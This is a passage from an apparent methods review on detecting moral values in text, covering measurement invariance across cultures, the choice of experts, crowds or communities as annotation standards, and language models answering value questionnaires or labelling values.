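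To see how the second explanation could work, suppose conservatives and liberals each write 1,000 posts, and 100 posts in each group express loyalty. A detector labels a post as loyalty whenever it mentions soldiers or the nation, which 300 conservative posts and 150 liberal ones do. The detector's counts show twice as much loyalty among conservatives, as the theory predicts, although both groups express it equally often. Its labels could also predict retweets, since people who write about soldiers tend to retweet each other. But the detector would miss the vignette about the cheerleader, which mentions neither soldiers nor the nation.

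In this case, failing the vignette test should count for more than passing the other two. A detector that follows the topic of a post would probably pass those two as well, so they don't help us decide whether this one detects loyalty. Using the party test to choose a detector can also make later research circular. If researchers choose a detector because it finds more loyalty in conservative posts, they can't then use it to show that conservatives write more about loyalty.

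Suppose another detector recognizes every loyalty vignette but hardly predicts the writers' questionnaire scores. A social media company could reasonably use it to find posts that express loyalty, provided it also works on ordinary posts, but would have no good reason to use it to decide which users are loyal.

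## Whether value labels mean the same across languages and cultures

Scharfbillig and colleagues had teams of experts label news articles and manifestos in nine languages, and the Hebrew team assigned values more often than the French team. Israeli journalists and politicians may write about values more, or the Hebrew team may have needed less evidence before assigning a label, and researchers can't tell which from the counts alone. To compare the counts across languages, they need measurement invariance, which means an instrument relates to its concept in the same way in every group.

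### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

Psychologists usually test invariance on questionnaires, with a model in which a single trait influences the answers to several questions. Person $j$'s answer to question $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\eta_j$ is how strongly the person holds the value. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer rises with each unit of $\eta_j$, the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when $\eta_j$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. Researchers fit the model in each group and check how much of it stays the same across groups.

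| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Whether the value has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

If the loadings differ, the groups' scores are in different units. If only the intercepts differ, the units are the same but the zeros are different, so we can compare changes within each group but not the groups' average scores. Similarly, if thermometers in two cities had the same degrees but different zeros, both could correctly show a five-degree rise from morning to afternoon, but we couldn't use their readings to tell which city was warmer.

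Suppose people in two countries care equally about nature, with an average trait score of 3 in each. A questionnaire has three statements, each with a loading of 1 in both countries. Every intercept is 0 except that of the recycling statement in country B. The law there requires recycling, so people agree with that statement more than their concern for nature would predict, and its intercept is 1.2.

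| Statement | Average in country A | Average in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving water | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Protecting forests | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recycling | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| All three | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Comparing the averages would lead to the false conclusion that people in B care more about nature. A bigger sample only makes the mistake look more certain. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 0.4 gap is five times its standard error with 200 people per country and about 16 times with 2,000.

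People in different countries can associate the same value with different behaviours. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the UK associated it with recycling.

Researchers could find the problem in this example because only one statement is affected. If the answers in B were 0.4 higher on all three statements, an invariance test couldn't detect the shift, because the data would look the same as if people in B really did care more about nature. This could happen if people in B agree more readily with any statement in a questionnaire.

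### Annotators with different thresholds

An annotator's threshold for using a label works like an intercept. Suppose posts express authority at strengths from 1 to 10, and teams in two countries would rank any set of posts identically by strength. Team A tags a post at 6 or above, and team B at 8 or above. Each team labels 100 posts from its own country, with ten posts at each strength. The two sets express authority equally, but team A tags 50 posts and team B tags 30, so a researcher might wrongly report that people in A's country appeal to authority far more often.

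Neither high agreement within each team nor a classifier's score on that team's own test set would reveal this. Correlations like those Stecker and Hopp calculated between original and translated detectors wouldn't either, because a constant difference doesn't change a correlation.

The remedy is to have both teams label some of the same posts. If team A tags 50 of them and team B tags 30, differences between the posts can't explain the gap, although translation could.

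### The record of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Psychologists have tested the questionnaires behind the label schemes much more thoroughly than the labels themselves. The results matter for the labels too, because if people in two countries understand purity differently when they answer questions about it, they may also disagree about which posts express it.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a poor record in cross-cultural comparisons. Iurino and Saucier tested its 20-question version across 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed for meaningful comparisons, as Atari, Haidt and colleagues report in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They also cite their own finding that researchers can't directly compare Iranians' raw scores with Americans'. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a more favourable result. In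 30 societies, the short questionnaire reproduced the five foundations, but its loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") cultures and others. This supports the claim that people in these societies distinguish five moral concerns, but it doesn't justify comparing how much they care about each.

The questionnaire can also fail within a single country. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students. The five-foundation model didn't fit their answers, and the questionnaire didn't reach weak invariance (equal loadings) between men and women.

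Atari and colleagues wrote a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with six statements for each of six foundations. They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each, who answered in one of six languages. They report strong evidence that the six-part structure held in all 19 countries, although one measure of fit (a CFI of 0.896) is just under the 0.90 that researchers often ask for.

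With so many groups, exactly equal intercepts are very unlikely. The team therefore used the alignment method to look for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across countries and only a few differ a lot. By a common rule of thumb, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% of them differ. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each statement in each country.

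| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can reliably compare scores on every foundation except purity. But loyalty only just qualifies, since one more differing intercept would have taken it over the limit, to 25.4%. The loadings barely differed, even for purity (2.6%), so comparing how purity relates to other variables looks much safer than comparing its averages.

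They trace the trouble with purity mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those two countries account for only ten of the 45 intercepts. Translation is unlikely to explain all of it, because people in Colombia, Mexico and Peru also answered in Spanish. Some of the trouble may come from the statements themselves. The statement that people should treat the human body like a temple varied most between countries, and across the whole sample it was more closely related to authority (0.37) than to purity (0.21). The statements about chastity and virginity had loadings of about 0.8 on purity, so a country's purity score may depend heavily on its attitudes to sex.

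Researchers are still extending these tests to more languages. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test a German version, including its invariance, on about 1,200 people.

### The record of the Schwartz questionnaires

Scharfbillig and colleagues chose Schwartz's values for their labels partly because they have stronger evidence across cultures than moral foundations do. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes people with various goals and asks respondents how much each person is like them.

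The European Social Survey measures Schwartz's ten basic values with a 21-question version of his Portrait Values Questionnaire. Davidov and colleagues tested this version on national samples from 20 countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that they had to merge some neighbouring values, which reduced the ten to seven. Those seven had equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts, so researchers could use the survey to study how values relate to other attitudes in each country, but national averages might not be comparable.

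Schwartz and his co-workers then developed a questionnaire with 57 questions for the 19 narrower values. *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tested it in eight countries and found scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports a much larger study of a revised version, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. The revised version measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. However, a scale can be reliable in every country and still have intercepts that differ between countries.

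The revised questionnaire has only three questions for each value, so researchers can't test the structure of one value by itself, as *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* notes about a comparison between regions. With three questions, the model estimates six quantities (three loadings and three error variances) from six numbers (three variances and three covariances), so it fits perfectly whatever people answer.

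Whether value scores are comparable can depend on age as well as nationality. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, four broad groups of Schwartz values reached scalar invariance between men and women but only metric invariance between age groups. Researchers can therefore compare the average scores of Chinese men and women on the study's questionnaire, but a gap between young and old could come from how each generation uses the scale.

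### One set of comments, 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compares how people in different countries label the same texts. Each of 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, rated how offensive 40 English-language comments were. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. These labels concern offensiveness rather than values, but the participants also completed the MFQ-2.

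Sub-Saharan Africa scored 1.36 on Prabhakaran and colleagues' group association index, North America 1.31, Western Europe 1.22 and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries) 1.00. A score of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. People in most regions agreed with each other more than with outsiders, but agreement was very low everywhere, at 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between them.

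Davani and colleagues also compared the majority votes of eight regions. For comments that mention groups such as Muslims or transgender people, the standard deviation of these votes averaged 0.47. If each vote was a yes or no, as the published examples suggest, tossing a coin for each region would give about 0.46. Each vote could come from as few as three raters, so much of the apparent disagreement between regions could be noise.

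People could also say that they didn't understand a comment, and did so about 6% of the time in North America, Oceania and Western Europe but only 2% of the time in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. This gap probably reflects how readily people admit that they don't understand, since people in the Sinosphere are unlikely to have understood English comments better than North Americans did. If so, regions may also differ in how readily people call something "extremely offensive".

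The moral questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has a similar problem. Agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises a score, so someone who readily agrees with everything will appear to hold every value strongly. Davani and colleagues sorted people into six clusters by their scores. One cluster, mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, agreed most with all six foundations. Another, mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere, agreed least with most of them. The clusters may differ in their values, in how readily they agree with statements, or in both.

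Half the study's participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. If the regional gaps are smaller among those who received the definition, some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people take "offensive" to mean.

### Nine language teams and one annotation guide

Scharfbillig and colleagues produced the value labels that became the dataset for the 2024 ValueEval competition. Their 66 annotators, in nine language teams, followed one guide and received the same training, and the team leaders met every week to settle difficult cases. Agreement on the ten basic values still varied greatly, from an alpha of 0.37 in the German team to 0.70 in the Greek team.

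Those figures can't show whether the Greek and German teams would label the same text alike, because nearly every team worked on texts from its own country. Differences in the labels could come from the teams, the texts or both. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that "annotator sensitivity" could explain some of the variation between languages, along with media coverage and conventions of political writing.

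Labels were checked across languages by translating the labelled passages into English, grouping those with similar wording and asking the team leaders to review groups with conflicting labels. However, the published example includes a Greek passage about Erdogan's closeness to Putin (labelled power), a German one about bringing Putin and Zelensky together (tolerance) and a Dutch one about a politician's relatives in a green party (tradition). Some of these passages share little more than names, so their labels should differ. The check may have caught some mistakes, but it provides little evidence on whether annotators in different languages used the same threshold for assigning a label.

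The annotators' practice round may already allow a better comparison. Before the main work began, every annotator practised on the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address, and the teams discussed the results among themselves. Comparing how often each team assigned each value to that speech would give a rough estimate of the teams' thresholds, although the annotators were still learning the task.

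*Human Value Detection (ValueEval)* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2024), the organizers' report on the competition, lists differences between the language teams among its challenges. The best entry had an F1 of only 0.39. The top two entries used multilingual models, while the next two used models designed for English and scored 0.28. Translation may have removed useful nuances. A system that can detect a text's original language can also learn that one team applies labels more freely than another, which would raise its score without making it better at identifying values. The classifiers in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, which train only on the English translations, are more likely to learn a mix of the nine teams' thresholds for applying a label.

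### Questionnaires for language models

Some researchers ask language models to complete value questionnaires in several languages and compare the averages. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) did this with the MFQ-2 on models including GPT-4o-mini. The English prompt told the model never to use words such as "it" and "as", and to avoid negative sentences about the subject. Those rules could affect the answers, and the effect might differ in a language where the banned words serve a different function.

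*GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Some of the questionnaires include reversed statements, which someone with the trait being measured should reject. People's scores on ordinary and reversed statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as they should. The models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with ordinary statements tended to agree with reversed ones too. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

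A model may score higher on loyalty in Arabic than in English only because it agrees more readily with statements in Arabic. The MFQ-2 has no reverse-worded statements that could reveal this. Evidence that people's scores are comparable across languages doesn't rule it out, because the model's answers may have a different cause than people's answers do.

Differences between languages could also come from the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a 62-statement ideology questionnaire on which models' answers differed between English, Spanish and French. The researchers repeated the experiment with machine translations instead of the official ones, and most of the differences remained. However, the gap between Mistral Large's Spanish and English economic scores shrank from 1.72 points to 1.19 and became less certain,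 even though the model's answers to the official and machine translations correlated at about 0.93. Answers to two translations can therefore correlate highly and still have noticeably different averages.

Comparing models with people from different countries also requires that the countries' averages be comparable with one another. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with Europeans, cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that value scores from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. On such a scale, a score closest to Sweden's average doesn't show that a model holds Swedish values.

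### Whether strict invariance is too much to ask

Researchers rarely find equal intercepts across many countries, and they disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. *GYROval* describes a dispute over emancipative values, an index created by Christian Welzel. Welzel and his co-authors consider requiring strict invariance too restrictive for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues defend the requirement.

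Approximate methods offer a compromise. Alignment tolerates a few large differences, while the Bayesian approach lets every intercept vary slightly. In the eight-country study of Schwartz values, ten of the 19 values passed the exact test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* applied the approximate test to the same data, and all 19 passed. The other nine values passed only because the standard was looser. But the exact standard is hardly realistic, since no question is likely to work identically in two countries, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference.

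The remaining differences matter if they could change the conclusion. In the recycling example, the bias in B's favour is 0.4. If people in B actually cared about nature one point more than people in A, the bias would exaggerate the gap but leave the order of the countries correct. If people in A cared 0.3 points more, the scores would wrongly put B ahead by 0.1. The 25% rule can't distinguish these cases because it counts how many intercepts differ, not how much they affect the comparison.

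Both sides should be able to accept a comparison that passes two checks. Researchers would first recalculate the countries' averages without the statements that work differently across countries, and see whether the ranking changes. They would then compare the new averages with something outside the questionnaire, such as behaviour. The second check is needed because dropping statements doesn't correct for people who agree with everything.

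Other researchers see a failure of invariance as a finding in its own right. To them, the odd intercept for recycling shows how people in country B express concern for nature. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Sokolov in which only one part of the emancipative values index, on "pro-choice" attitudes, was equivalent across countries. On this view, the result suggests that people outside the West don't group these values as the index does, and that difference is more interesting than any ranking of countries.

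But invariance can also fail for mundane reasons. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reports only configural invariance among health professionals in California, France and China. The researchers suggest that respondents from different cultures may have understood the wording differently, and that the desire to give a respectable answer may vary by country. Also, everyone in California answered online, while some people in France and China answered on paper.

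Anyone who interprets a failure as a cultural difference should therefore predict in advance which statements will fail and where. The gap should remain after a new translation and when everyone takes the survey in the same way. If people in B express concern for nature by recycling and people in A by saving water, the gap should also reverse on a statement about saving water.

Researchers can run a similar test on value labels, using posts that every team has labelled. If correcting for each team's threshold makes the labels agree, the teams probably share a concept of authority, and researchers can compare the corrected counts. If one team still tags posts about respecting grandparents and another tags only posts about police and government, no correction will make the counts comparable. Researchers should then report what each team means by authority instead of ranking the countries.

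## Experts, crowdworkers or affected communities as the reference standard

If two language teams mean different things by authority, researchers can report both meanings, but a developer who trains or tests a classifier has to decide which labels count as correct. Those labels are the reference standard. Many of the datasets described so far took theirs from undergraduates or crowdworkers, who are cheap and easy to recruit. Whether these labels can be a standard for anyone else depends on what they are meant to represent.

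### What the label claims

When annotators give a moral label, they may be applying a theory's category, judging what is right, or reporting what a community believes. Here is how the three differ for the white lie.

| Use of the label | Example | Suitable judge | What could show the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a theory's category | Kant's ethics forbids the lie | Someone trained in the theory | The theory's own texts and definitions |
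| Judging what is right | Telling the lie is wrong | Disputed | A better argument, or a fact the judge missed |
| Reporting what a community holds | Most members of a congregation condemn white lies | A good sample of the members | A larger or better survey |

A Kant scholar can apply Kant's theory without believing it, but has no special knowledge of what members of a congregation think. The members know their own views but may not know Kant's theory well enough to apply it. Problems arise when researchers collect labels for one use, such as applying a theory, and then treat them as evidence for another, such as describing what a community believes.

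### The case for experts

The argument for letting moral philosophers set the standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning well about moral questions is a skill.
2. Training in moral philosophy improves it.
3. The improvement carries over to the cases in the dataset.
4. So philosophers' labels are more likely to be right than other people's.

The first premise is plausible, since people often overlook considerations or contradict themselves. The second is most plausible for applying theories, which philosophers study for years. It is less plausible for verdicts on dilemmas, because philosophers get little feedback on whether those are right, whereas a radiologist who misreads a scan may learn of the mistake from a biopsy.

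Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the third premise in 2012 by giving professional philosophers pairs of hypothetical cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, and pushing someone into its path. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In a 2015 follow-up, a forced pause for reflection didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less prone to it.

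These experiments are good evidence against treating a philosopher's quick verdict on a hard case as the right answer, but weaker evidence against philosophers' ability to say which considerations matter or what a theory implies. Philosophers normally defend their views in writing and in front of critics, which the experiments didn't allow.

### Rubrics written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) uses experts to judge reasoning instead of verdicts, which is the role this evidence supports. Its 53 experts have training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and about two-thirds have doctorates. They wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of affection. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each list. A language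 model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

To test the criteria, experts wrote deliberately weak, middling and strong answers to 30 dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. Other experts wrote strong answers that argued for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first strong answers. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.05 to +0.09, so any bias towards one conclusion is probably small.

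Two experts also independently judged whether models' answers met the criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. This shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply, but not that they are right. Nobody measured how similar two philosophers' lists of criteria would be if they wrote them separately. A reviewer who edits a finished list will probably keep most of it, just as crowdworkers approved most of the values that GPT-4 had written. The experts' backgrounds could have affected the criteria, because 83% were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men.

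The case for experts is strongest in a set of 150 scenarios for which they wrote criteria strictly within one of five moral theories. A philosopher who rejects David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people, can still write good criteria for it. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged only 56.7% on contractarianism, compared with 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism.

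On the main set, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. These averages are from the paper's table; its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores partly reflect faults in the experts' criteria. They gave newer models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a dilemma. According to a language-model judge, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even weak models can list the relevant considerations, but the judge may instead have accepted loose matches. This could be checked by having the judge compare the philosophers' criteria with a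 model's list for a different dilemma, where it should find few matches.

In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers listed. Nearly half of the models' extra considerations concerned "practical wisdom or framing", such as suggesting concrete steps. Without that category, the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only considerations falls from 2.3 to 1.6. On consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers had slightly more unique considerations than the models (917 to 878).

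MoReBench instructed philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as failing this requirement and rewrote them. Another model reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar's argument has merit, because some criteria made several demands at once. But the rise in scores doesn't show that the new criteria are better, since making any test easier raises scores. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 89.9. The rewritten criteria should be tested on whether they separate weak answers from strong ones, a test the originals passed. Philosophers who don't know which version is which should also judge whether the rewriting removed anything important.

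Zhu and Lazar add that we can't tell whether a score of about 60% is good or bad without human answers for comparison. MoReBench's 30 strong expert answers could help, but their average score of 0.53 is hard to interpret because the MoReBench paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, while its printed formula gives values from −1 to 1. If the score is on the 0 to 100 scale, the expert answers satisfied 53% of the weighted criteria, far below the models' average of about 71%. If it follows the formula, they satisfied about 77%, slightly more than the models.

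### When lay people judge the experts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with both philosophers and lay people, and asked other lay people to judge the answers. The judges saw two answers at a time and chose the better one on five points, such as which had best identified the morally relevant features. The researchers turned these choices into a score $\beta$ for each source, using the Bradley–Terry model:

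$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The researchers set the score of lay people's answers to 0. On 12 published vignettes, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it would beat a lay answer about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote 12 new vignettes that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, no model was significantly better than lay people at identifying relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.35, would beat a lay answer only about 41% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, but the reversal suggests that tests can mislead when their author has already picked out everything relevant.

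The philosophers answered only the new vignettes, and they didn't differ significantly from lay people on any of the five points. This seems to weaken the case for using experts, but the comparison had several flaws. For each vignette, the researchers hand-picked the best of about five or six lay answers but the best of only three philosophers' answers, which favours the lay people. They also designed the study to detect a gap of about 60 to 40, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

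The judges may not have recognized expertise either. On average, 73% of them agreed on which answer was better, which Kilov and colleagues consider good consistency. But with eight or nine judges per comparison, the larger side would average about 64% even if every judge chose at random. If philosophers notice considerations that most people overlook, lay judges could overlook them too.

The same problem affects a better-known result. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

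This validates the claim that readers found the model's advice at least as good. A company could reasonably use it to predict whether customers will accept a model's advice. It doesn't show that the advice was right, because readers may prefer an answer for its warmth or fluency, or because it agrees with them. To test for this, researchers could plant a serious moral mistake in some of the answers and see whether the ratings fall. The result also doesn't validate value labels, since good advice can come with a poor list of the values at stake.

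### The case for crowds

A crowd can be a good standard either because it represents a population whose views the researchers want to know or because its members' mistakes cancel out. Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem formalizes the second reason. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance.

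Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used crowd judgments to train Delphi, the model whose public demo later supplied the situations in ValuePrism. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" as wrong and "killing a bear to save a child" as okay. It matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of new items from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading model at the time.

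In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the team returns to the project and gives two reasons for starting from crowds. First, rules conflict in real situations, such as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and examples can capture how people resolve these conflicts. Second, learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The team traces the approach to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for principles behind people's moral judgments.

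Rawls's procedure is an awkward precedent for the Norm Bank, however. It relied on "competent" judges, who had to be reasonable, well informed and sympathetic, and on judgments they had made carefully and without a personal stake. The Norm Bank's judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and nobody selected them for the qualities Rawls required.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi turns a description of opinions into a moral verdict. They argue that a model trained on people's judgments can at best reproduce what those people would say, but Delphi outputs "It's wrong", which is a claim about how people ought to act. In their view, Delphi therefore treats the average opinion as correct, though average opinion has often been badly mistaken, for example about slavery.

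Talat and colleagues contrast morality with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Unlike the ox's weight, a moral answer can't be checked by measurement. Even if moral questions have right answers, Condorcet's theorem requires each person to be right more often than not and to err independently. Shared prejudice breaks both conditions. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility towards Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe.

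They also object that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. People can argue with a judge or a columnist, but not with a blend of thousands of crowdworkers' answers. The problem soon showed in the public demo, which said that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The website added a disclaimer within days.

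Jiang and colleagues partly reply to this in a later paper. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of US participants, and they release the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". They concede that a model trained on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices. Their proposed remedy also comes from Rawls, who later argued that principles of justice should correct common opinion as well as draw on it.

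That reply answers the charge that the team mistakes popular opinion for moral truth. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about Delphi's output, which is still phrased as a verdict rather than as a description such as "About 80% of these crowdworkers would call this wrong". The 2025 paper also moves from describing the crowd's opinions to treating them as correct when it notes that GPT-4 matched only 79.5% of the crowd's labels and concludes that such models have a limited "moral sense". Unless those labels are correct, a low match shows only that GPT-4 often differed from these crowdworkers.

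Researchers also disagree about what the labels cover. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice and not a moral judgment. Jiang and colleagues say they included social conventions on purpose, because some psychologists see no clear line between conventions and morals. That is a fair defence of labels about manners, but it doesn't apply to the soy milk example because an allergy isn't a convention.

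If Delphi is purely descriptive, as its makers say, it should be tested against other ways of describing opinion. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, suggest surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Delphi's 92.8% match with held-out labels can't replace these, because those labels came from the same sources as the training data.

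### The case for affected communities

There are three possible reasons to let members of a community, or the people a text targets, set the standard. They may know what words mean in their setting, for example that an apparent slur is a greeting among friends. They are the best source on what they themselves value. Wrong labels can also harm them, as when a platform removes their posts. The first two are reasons to expect more accurate labels from them. The third is a reason to give them a say in how a system uses the labels, even if their own labels are no more accurate than anyone else's.

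In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Nitesh Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters' identity affects how they label toxicity. They recruited three pools of raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither, and had each pool rate the same online comments. Identity significantly affected how people rated comments that mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. The choice of pool therefore affects researchers' results, but the study doesn't show which pool is right.

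Desmond Patton and colleagues (2019) compared how Chicago-based experts who knew the community and graduate students labelled 1,851 tweets with images, taken from a project on aggression and loss among gang-involved young people. The researchers concluded that the differences between the two groups were worth studying and that such tweets call for local expertise. The local experts' advantage here came mainly from knowing what the tweets meant, and students could learn some of that by asking the experts.

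Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose whose judgments count. A model first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a text. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men, and the system selects annotators who match and combines their predicted labels into a verdict. When the researchers asked practitioners to design juries, the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

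Suppose 60% of a targeted group and 20% of everyone else would call a comment hurtful. The table shows how the expected result for a jury of 12 depends on its make-up.

| Jurors from the targeted group | Expected share who call it hurtful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 53% |

If a majority decides, only the last jury would be likely to call the comment hurtful. Ordinary majority voting also depends on who the annotators are, but nobody has to choose or defend the mix. Jury learning makes the choice explicit, so people can argue about it. But it doesn't determine which jury is fair, and because it relies on predicted votes, a juror whose votes the model predicts badly isn't really represented.

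One objection to all these methods is that members of the same community, such as women or believers, disagree with each other, much as raters from the same group did in Prabhakaran and colleagues' chatbot study. Researchers can respond by reporting the spread of answers and any subgroups instead of one community label. They should also ask people separately what they think and what they believe their community expects, since someone can describe a norm accurately while rejecting it.

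Whether a few raters can speak for thousands of people, which critics also dispute, depends on what the raters are asked. If four members of a community independently explain that a phrase is a greeting, they are probably right, because members share that kind of knowledge. Four members who all disapprove of divorce are much weaker evidence of what the community thinks. If 60% of members disapprove, four members chosen at random will all disapprove 13% of the time. Volunteers and official representatives can be less typical than random members, so how researchers recruit raters matters as well as how many they recruit.

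### One post with three labels

Suppose someone writes in a forum for a small religious community, "She went to the police about her husband before she went to the elders." Researchers ask which moral foundation the post expresses. An expert on Moral Foundations Theory chooses authority, because the writer seems to complain that the woman bypassed her leaders. Most crowdworkers choose care, because they picture a woman in danger. Of 20 randomly chosen members of the community, 14 choose loyalty. They explain that the elders have no formal power, but members see going to the police first as exposing the community to outsiders.

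The expert's label supports the claim that the post fits the theory's definition of authority, provided that the expert understood the post. The members know what the writer meant, and their explanation suggests that the expert misunderstood the post. An expert who knows the theory's categories and heard this explanation should probably switch the label to loyalty, which the theory uses for obligations to one's group.

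The crowdworkers' label is evidence of how outsiders would react to the post, which a platform might want to know. But the label is poor evidence of what the writer expressed, since nothing in the post shows concern for the woman.

The members' label supports the claim that people in the community would tend to read the post as an accusation of disloyalty. Because only 20 members labeled it, the share of the community that would read it this way could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If the six who disagreed were mostly young women, the researchers should report that.

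None of the three labels supports the claim that the woman acted wrongly, because nobody was asked whether she did. A model that turned the 14 votes into "It's wrong" would present a community's reading of a post as a moral verdict. Someone defending the woman could point to the danger she was in, and that argument would be just as strong if all 20 members had chosen loyalty.

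## Language models as annotators of values

Collecting labels from experts, crowdworkers or community members is slow, so many researchers now have a language model label texts instead. The wording of the prompt can change these labels considerably.

### What goes into the prompt

A basic prompt describes the task, gives instructions, supplies the text and sets the form of the answer. Researchers can add definitions of the values, labelled examples or a request for reasoning. They also decide whether to ask about all the values in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each, and whether to request a yes-or-no answer or a score.

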